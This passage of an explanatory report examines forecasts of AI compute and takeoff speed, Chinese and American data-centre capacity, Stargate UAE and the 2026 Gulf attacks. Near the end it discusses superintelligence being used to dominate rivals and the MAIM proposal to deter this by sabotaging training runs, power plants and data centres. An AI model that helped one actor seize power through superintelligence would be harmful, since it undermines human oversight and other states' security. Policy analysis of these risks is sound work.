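| Generating training data with AI | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
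| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving users | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

His totals have been accurate so far. He forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's first count was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and its later estimate was about 20 million. He expected the leading company to use an average of one million in 2025, and OpenAI did if its fleet grew steadily that year. OpenAI would also average close to four million in 2026 if it reaches 5.5 gigawatts by December and fills the new capacity with GB200 chips.

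The split between uses was less accurate, and Dean called that part of the forecast a best guess. He put serving users at 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about half. (Anthropic is closer to his 2026 figure, since paying customers took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of that year.)

His estimate that experiments used 4% of compute in 2024, and training runs 40%, looks further off. Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments and other research. In the forecast, compute for experiments grows about 525-fold from 2024 to late 2027, because the company has 60 times as much compute and gives experiments almost nine times the share. If experiments already took a third of the compute in 2024, their compute would grow only about 60-fold.

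### Would anyone pay for it?

*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from soon after the scenario came out, objected that AI 2027 had data-centre investment reaching $500 billion a year while the leading company earned only $26 billion. It argued that investors would tolerate losses until the next recession or market fall and then demand profits. AI companies would have to turn to advertising or customer-service software within 12 to 18 months. They would work less on automating AI research, which earns nothing until it succeeds, and progress would slow.

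Revenue has since grown about as fast as the scenario needed. Dean projected $14 billion for the leading company in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. OpenAI had about $12 billion in annual revenue in late 2025 and expected $36 billion for 2026, somewhat below the forecast. But Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One of the people who graded AI 2027's predictions wrote in a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

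Dean's forecast of $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 is also close to the roughly $550 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on course to spend on AI.

The essay was right that revenue would not cover this spending. OpenAI's expected revenue and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate add up to about $104 billion a year, a fifth of what the four companies are spending, although those companies' chips also serve other customers. The essay was wrong about how soon investors would lose patience. The next increase is harder to fund, because Dean projects that AI data-centre spending will reach $1 trillion in 2027, and three of the four companies already had negative free cash flow in late 2026. A reply to the essay suggested that if independent labs ran out of money, frontier research could continue inside profitable companies such as Google, or with state support.

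### From coding to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. They define it as an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for every human researcher on 5% of its compute. Based on Dean's numbers, the leading company could run about 300,000 copies of its AI at around 20 times human thinking speed.

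AI 2027 then estimates how long human researchers would take to reach each further milestone using the same hardware but no AI help. It divides that time by the speed-up from AI to get the calendar time.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human but faster | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
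| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

During the first stage, the speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times. If it averages 12 times, four years of human work takes four months. AI 2027 also gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case this stage takes no time. Over all three stages, 118 years of human work fits into 13 months, with no increase in training compute. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence is very wide, running from June 2027 to after 2100.

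Most of the disagreement is about the speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The research speed-up would come from using compute better, by giving all the chips to the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before they waste a run.

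AI 2027 relied on informal polls to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress. The forecasters guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would progress 40% as fast, and those with a thirtieth, 22% as fast. A researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, so progress speeds up by 30 × 0.22, or about sevenfold. The forecasters multiplied this by three because there would be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best human. They then lowered the estimate because many copies would think alike, which left a 26-fold speedup. Another method, which multiplied together the gains from each improvement to the research process, gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

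Very little evidence supports the 40% figure. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 60%, but answers ranged from 20% to 100%. If the figure were 20%, the sevenfold gain would shrink to just under threefold, and the final speed-up would be about 10 instead of 26.

### Can research labour replace compute?

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only experiments improve algorithms, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could not speed up its research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains the scenario's response that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. It notes that better algorithms have supplied about half of AI scaling since 2020. But compute for experiments also grew throughout that period, so this does not show how fast algorithms would improve without more chips.

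Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, applies it to AI:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, including work by AI, all relative to today. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour replaces compute. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so with compute fixed at today's level (K = 1), the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour is added. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. The table applies the formula to different amounts of labour, with compute fixed.

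| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a long acceleration on fixed hardware. It found no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but an estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4. At that value, software progress could never go more than about six times as fast as today, and it would slow again as good ideas became harder to find. The takeoff forecast's 250-fold speed-up would require ρ to be above about −0.13, and its 2,000-fold speed-up would require ρ to be above about −0.09. Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

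Forethought replies that those estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways to use the inputs they have. AI systems that do research and think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

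Another argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that progress does not require near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that it would continue on fixed hardware, because labs could run more and more small and medium-sized experiments during those years.

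Forethought gives most weight to the possibility that labs could improve AI without compute-heavy experiments, for example by building better supporting software around their models. Compute would stop an acceleration only if it held back every such route. Forethought also finds a ceiling below ten implausible, because abundant researchers could optimise so many things, and considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. In that range, compute would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration but could stop the later ones. Overall, the note estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

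*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a different objection. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If 1% of research time goes to something AI can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the total speed-up can't exceed 100-fold, however fast the rest becomes. For a 250-fold speed-up, that share must be below 0.4%. With more than a century of human work to compress, even a small delay at each step adds up.

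The AI Futures Project has since moved somewhat closer to the sceptics. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the scenario's models, better coding helps less as compute for experiments becomes scarce. A fast takeoff then usually depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even on fixed hardware. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until the lab gets more chips. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year, and 60% within three years. The AI Futures Project says a mid-2026 revision slowed the takeoff further by including the need to train a new model before a lab benefits from a better algorithm.

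### If compute growth halves

A simple model shows how much a fast takeoff depends on new chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates the engineering work in machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress follows the equation

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it spends on research, and φ(F) measures how productive research is with AI of capability F. In the model, φ rises tenfold from start to finish. The exponent of one half is the research elasticity, which means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. It also means that a tenth of the compute gives 32% of the pace, slightly more pessimistic than the 40% in the takeoff forecast.

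Compute doubles every six months, which matches the fourfold yearly growth at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Research capacity, the square root of research compute, therefore doubles every 12 months. Gan sets φ so that the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure from an AI Futures Project example. Over those 18 months, the lab does as much research as it would have done in 31.7 months at its starting capacity:

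(2^(18/12) − 1) × 12 / ln 2 = 31.7

The amount of research needed stays the same if compute grows more slowly. Suppose growth halves, so that compute doubles every 12 months and research capacity every 24. The takeoff time T then solves

(2^(T/24) − 1) × 24 / ln 2 = 31.7

which gives 22.5 months. If compute stops growing altogether, the takeoff takes 31.7 months. Gan also considers a slower takeoff of 36 months, and the same calculation applies. The dates in the table assume that it begins in July 2028.

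| Compute growth | If the takeoff would have lasted 18 months | If it would have lasted 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months (January 2030) | 36 months (July 2031) |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months (May 2030) | 52 months (November 2032) |
| None | 32 months (February 2031) | 121 months (August 2038) |

Halving compute growth lengthens a fast takeoff by less than five months, because there is little time for new chips to arrive anyway. It lengthens a slow takeoff by 16 months. Chip supply during the takeoff therefore matters much more if the takeoff is slow.

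Slower compute growth would also delay the start of the takeoff. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth doubles the wait for AI to reach a given time horizon. If full coding automation would otherwise have come 18 months after the end of 2026, it would instead come 36 months after. The takeoff itself would take an extra 4.5 months, so the total delay would be 22.5 months, most of it before AI can do much of the research.

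These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because Gan assumes both the elasticity and the tenfold gain in productivity. The delay depends on the elasticity. If it were 1, halving compute growth would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by eight months instead of 4.5.

Gan built the model to study agreements between rival powers to pause AI development. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes research can advance faster than it could have at the start. In his example, a country six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause continues, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this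 to 31.8 months. Slower compute growth should also make an agreement last longer, since each country would have more time to detect and respond to a breach.

### How the scenario compares with 2026

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace at the start of 2026. By mid-2026, the group estimated 70% to 90%. An outside count in April, *AI 2027 Tracker*, classed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring compute in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project has seen no sign of this.

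The estimated contribution of AI to research scored much lower than most other measures, partly because the group now thinks AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than it believed at the time.

The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Their December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than their old model did, mainly because they expected less help from AI along the way. They now forecast an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and slightly earlier in the next update. His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.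 These forecasts assume governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down.

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up coding inside the labs. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers work twice as fast with AI, a speed-up of 2, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when the speed-up reaches 20. For that, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

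That date depends on how much AI speeds up people's work, which nobody measures well. In surveys of Anthropic staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But the first figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users and the second is a geometric mean, so they are not directly comparable, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who find AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04x, the same method gives a wait of 44 months, until early 2030. Forecasts based on time horizons and revenue agree with the 2028 date, but they share much of the same model, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views.

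Evidence from the labs' own research suggests that AI helps but still needs people. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still could not complete most four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own. Anthropic's pace has doubled, which METR tentatively attributes mostly to AI's help. That is a large effect, but well below the fivefold speed-up of software research that AI 2027 forecasts from a superhuman coder.

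Labs are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies about 1.8 times as much agent work from the same compute. This supports the argument that software can make up for some missing hardware. But the labs' compute was also growing quickly, so neither this gain nor Anthropic's faster progress shows that the feedback loop would sustain itself on a fixed number of chips.

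Outsiders may not be able to tell whether AI is speeding up its own research. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, and the labs are best placed to track it. They expect individual labs to be reluctant to share these figures for fear of competitors and regulators, so they suggest industry-wide or government-brokered agreements on what to measure and disclose. In the meantime, they advise governments to treat forecasts like AI 2027 as they treat military contingencies, preparing for a plausible and dangerous case without first agreeing on how likely it is.

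## Colossus 2, Horinger and Stargate UAE: where computing power is concentrated

If AI systems come to do most AI research, whoever has the most chips will be able to run the most AI researchers. Governments therefore want to know where the chips are and who controls them. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceX runs American chips for itself and other American companies. The Chinese technology company Huawei fills its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia with chips it designed. Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, will hold American chips that an Emirati company will probably own and OpenAI will use.

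The table draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Huawei Horinger* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (all 2026). The Colossus 2 figures date from August 2026 and the others from November.

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | Nvidia GB300 in the first phase |
| IT power now | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts | None confirmed |
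| H100-equivalents now | 1,112,000 | 81,000 | None confirmed |
| Estimated cost so far | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion | – |
| Projected IT power | 1,531 megawatts in early 2027 | 351 megawatts in early 2028 | 1,000 megawatts in early 2028 |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 1,824,000 | 141,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceX | Huawei | Probably G42 |
| Users | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | Unknown | OpenAI |

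Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. The 14-fold gap exists because Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much electrical power for IT equipment and its chips provide about 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt. The research firm SemiAnalysis found the same ratio between Nvidia's newest chips and Huawei's, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Horinger was about two years behind the world's largest AI data centres in size when it reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. The largest in August 2024 was a Google site in Nebraska, which Epoch AI puts at 80,000.

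A campus in Ulanqab, near Horinger, is larger than the Horinger site and is possibly used by ByteDance. It has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

### How Epoch estimated Horinger's capacity

The Colossus 2 estimate is the easier of the two to trust because SpaceX's prospectus lists the chips. It describes clusters of 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s, plus an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s. Counting each chip as 2.53 H100s, those 440,000 chips equal 1.11 million H100s. Epoch used the cooling equipment and gas turbines to check that the expansion had opened by June.

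Huawei has published no such list, so Epoch had to work from the buildings to the chips:

1. Analysts looked for buildings with enough cooling for AI. They found them in two of the campus's three zones.
2. They estimated the power from the cooling towers, as at other sites. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs that a building was working, such as water vapour above the towers and the coloured blurs that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Three of the four passed.
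4. They reduced the power figures to allow for empty racks. Reports put rack occupancy in the surrounding district at about 76%.
5. They used Huawei's chip sales, with an allowance for installation time, to estimate which chips it had put in. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's peak speed, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the total.

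The site's power equipment gives a rough check on the second step. Xataka reports that the substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230 megawatts. After Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and losses, 304 megawatts would run 217 to 253 megawatts of computing equipment. That is less than the 286 megawatts the cooling could support, but enough for four buildings at 76% occupancy.

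Official statistics are also consistent with the estimate. The district has 62 computing centres with 143,000 petaflops of AI capacity, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, as is often the case with Chinese totals, it equals about 145,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's site would account for a little over half of it.

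No plausible error in these steps would close the 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2. Epoch's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, puts Horinger at 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% to 10% of Colossus 2. If its racks were full, Horinger would have about 107,000.

The projection for 2028 is less certain because it depends on one building, whose opening date Epoch estimated from how long similar ones took to build. Epoch also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

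The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit because it measures only peak speed, while a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software. The new building is projected to hold about 76,000 of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, but these add only 37,000 H100-equivalents. Each one therefore counts for about half an H100, which is less than the older 910C counts for.

Announcements from China need the same caution as American ones. In August 2026, the green technology company Envision announced the completion of the world's largest AI computing facility, also in Ulanqab. Envision designed the building for up to a million AI chips, according to China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many have been installed. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a million chips would need 1.5 gigawatts.

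TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. The chips would add about as much computing power as Horinger has now. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek currently plans to use them to serve users, not to train models.

### Compute by country

The United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The figure for China is less certain because estimates differ in what they count.

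| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Chinese total, via Tao | June 2025 | About 0.8 million | Computing centres in China |
| ChinaTalk, from chip supply | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Chips in China and remote access abroad |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Compute that China's AI users and developers need |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 4.6 million | Chips in China, plus about 1 million through foreign clouds |
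| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 | 8.8 million | The same, with 2.8 million through foreign clouds |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates that nearly match. One analyst added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access, while a colleague worked separately from demand. Their agreement is limited evidence because the demand estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how much of the fleet is in use. It takes the minimum needed to train and run China's models, 558,000 H100-equivalents, and divides it by the share of the whole fleet working at any moment. ChinaTalk uses 20% but considers 10% to 30% plausible, which puts the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100-equivalents.

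The larger estimates come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and were reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews. They imply that China's share of world compute is shrinking even though its own total is growing quickly. China would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 9% of a likely world total of 53 million. A year later it would have 8.8 million, or 6% to 8% of a world total between 113 million and 137 million.

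Measured by electricity, China has about 43% as much working data-centre capacity as the United States. SemiAnalysis counts about 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Another 50 gigawatts are under construction or announced in China. Data centres there typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, and power in Ulanqab costs less than half as much as in Beijing.

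China does not yet have enough comparable chips to fill those buildings. By the institute's figures, there are about 3.6 million H100-equivalents inside China, which would use less than 8 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency. The rest of the 24 gigawatts of capacity probably serves ordinary computing or is partly unused.

Domestic production won't change this soon, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

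All such shares depend on whether analysts count chips by location, owner or user. Stargate UAE will add to the Emirates' total if chips are counted by location, and to America's if they are counted by user. The institute counts chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia as part of China's compute, but a survey of buildings in China would miss them. Adding up the sites in Epoch's satellite database would not give reliable shares, because the database has large gaps and includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

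### Compute by company

According to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned about a tenth. Much of Google's compute serves cloud customers. The next table shows how much compute each frontier lab was using, rather than how much it owned, based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column is calculated from an assumed worldwide total of 16 million working H100-equivalents.

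| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The intervals overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. The table is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than any lab was using nine months earlier.

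### The terms of Stargate UAE

News reports often confuse the UAE–US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, with Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) names the Emirati AI company G42 as the builder of Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Nvidia agreed to supply its GB300 systems for the first phase, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle back UAE-leg of global Stargate AI mega-project* (2025).

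The cost figures are confused in the same way. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, put the cost of the 5-gigawatt project at more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion in 2025 (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt alone, which is much more likely because it matches Epoch's price for a gigawatt of total power, including chips. At that price, five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion.

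No source has confirmed that any of Stargate UAE is running. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first chips had arrived and the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Epoch expected those 200 megawatts to come online in December 2026, but its latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed two partly finished buildings.

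Stargate UAE can grow only as fast as the United States licenses chips for it. Epoch cites reports of an agreement that lets G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch estimates the first 200 megawatts at 253,000 H100-equivalents, which equals 100,000 Blackwell chips, or one year's allowance. The remaining 1.77 million H100-equivalents would need about 700,000 Blackwell chips, or seven years of licences. Two years of licences would be enough only if each newer chip matched almost nine H100s. A delay to Nvidia's next generation, or a smaller licence, would push back Epoch's completion date of early 2028.

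In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved a first purchase by G42 of up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, and required the company to meet security and reporting rules.

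### For and against building in Abu Dhabi

Supporters first cite money and power. The Emirati fund MGX was one of Stargate's first investors, and Al Otaiba said the UAE plans to invest $1.4 trillion in America over ten years, across AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing.

The full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, so new generating capacity has to be built. But state-backed companies in the UAE plan power plants, grid lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. The National reports that a $6.1 billion solar and battery project should deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027, and that a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres is under construction.

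Supporters also argue that selling American chips to the Gulf keeps Gulf countries from buying Chinese ones. Al Otaiba told an American audience that the UAE was "all in on American tech". A smaller buyer could switch to Huawei, but Huawei would struggle to supply a project as large as Stargate UAE. The project's first 200 megawatts need three times the computing power of Horinger, and Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers in China.

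One objection to Stargate UAE is that its chips could end up serving China. A rack of 72 GB300s is hard to move unnoticed, but a Chinese company could rent time on it from abroad, perhaps through an intermediary. Chinese companies already use foreign clouds, and the Institute for Progress expects that use to nearly triple by the end of 2027. The UAE has promised to cut AI ties with China, but this would prevent such rentals only if somebody checks who the customers are.

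Another objection, which Aschenbrenner raised in 2024, is that a host government could seize the site or threaten to. How much this matters depends on the site's size. Two hundred megawatts is about 4% of the capacity forecasters expected OpenAI to have at the end of 2026, while five gigawatts is nearly all of it. For now, the US government also has leverage, because the UAE needs a new batch of chips every year.

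The third objection was mostly theoretical until 2026.

### The attacks of 2026

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon's status page still listed disrupted cloud services in the region, Reuters reported.

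In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was a target during the war. Neither Reuters nor The National reported damage to Stargate UAE. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

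By September, officials were redesigning the rest of the campus as a network of smaller sites across the country, according to four of Reuters' sources. They were considering underground halls, air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned".

Dispersing the campus has drawbacks, because every extra site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A dispersed campus would be better suited to serving users than to training, and its supporters also emphasise serving users. Al Otaiba said the campus could serve about half the world's population.

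### What a national lead is worth

The argument for concentrating compute in one country is that its labs will reach dangerous capabilities first and can use the lead to make their systems safe or to deter rivals. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has about a 16-fold advantage in training compute, yet finds that the best Chinese models are only 6.5 months behind. Critics of export controls can read the small gap as a sign that compute hardly matters.

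The two numbers are compatible, though. In Whitfill and colleagues' fit, time horizon rises with training compute to the power 0.454, so 16 times the compute makes the horizon about 3.5 times as long. Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, a pace at which a 3.5-fold gain takes six to seven months. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes equally good algorithms and a 16-fold difference in the compute used to train each model. The institute also attributes part of China's progress to training on other models' outputs. But the result suggests that even a very large advantage in compute gives a lead of only months when progress is fast, though those months could matter more if AI begins to automate research.

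Larger American investments strengthen the US lead in computing power, as China's falling share shows. Export policy could offset part of this gain. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the published performance of the two companies' chips and their likely production, and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. If he is right, the sales would give China computing power it could not have produced itself.

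### Power in a few private hands

The five labs used about 38% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a few executives decide how to use it. If one of these companies automated its research well before the others, its managers would control something that governments might want but could not quickly copy. Gulf money also brings in a state, since Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser.

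No single company is close to a monopoly at present. OpenAI, the largest user, had 28% of the five labs' total. Renting also splits control. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic uses part of it, so each can disrupt the other's plans. Governments can also regulate frontier AI more easily when only a few companies develop it.

Bigger plans strengthen the concern about concentration because few companies can raise enough money for a site this large. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion and should reach $58 billion in early 2027. More spending could spread compute more widely only if much of it went to clouds that rent to anyone, but the two leading labs have been taking a growing share of the total.

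### Targets for sabotage

Gigawatt sites are easy to find and depend on equipment that is hard to replace. An attacker could stop one by disabling its power supply, without touching the chips. Colossus 2, for example, gets much of its power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. When civil rights and environmental groups sued to shut down the turbines in 2026, xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview.

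*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this weakness to create stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack power plants or data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to kill civilians and start a wider war.

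Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't see how close a project is to superintelligence. They can see chips and buildings but not an algorithmic breakthrough, so a state could strike too late or attack a harmless project. Even friendly outsiders have trouble seeing inside the labs. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic's progress. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the Cold War analogy. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power, because it fears what a rival's software may soon do.

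Destroying a data centre also leaves any copies of the model weights stored elsewhere. A lab with spare capacity could resume from them.

The Gulf attacks are only a weak test of the idea, because nobody there was on the verge of superintelligence and Iran was fighting a wider war. Iran showed that a state can damage data centres from a distance, and its threats changed the plans for the Abu Dhabi campus. But the attacks and threats did not stop the project, and the hosts responded by hardening and dispersing their data centres.

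As investment increases, the largest sites are growing somewhat faster than the world's total compute, so more is at risk at each one. Even so, Colossus 2 has only about 2% of that total. Destroying it might interrupt one training run, but an attacker would have to hit dozens of sites to stop a country's AI programme. Growth therefore makes the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on more credible against a single project but less credible against a whole country.

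### Sites few enough to inspect

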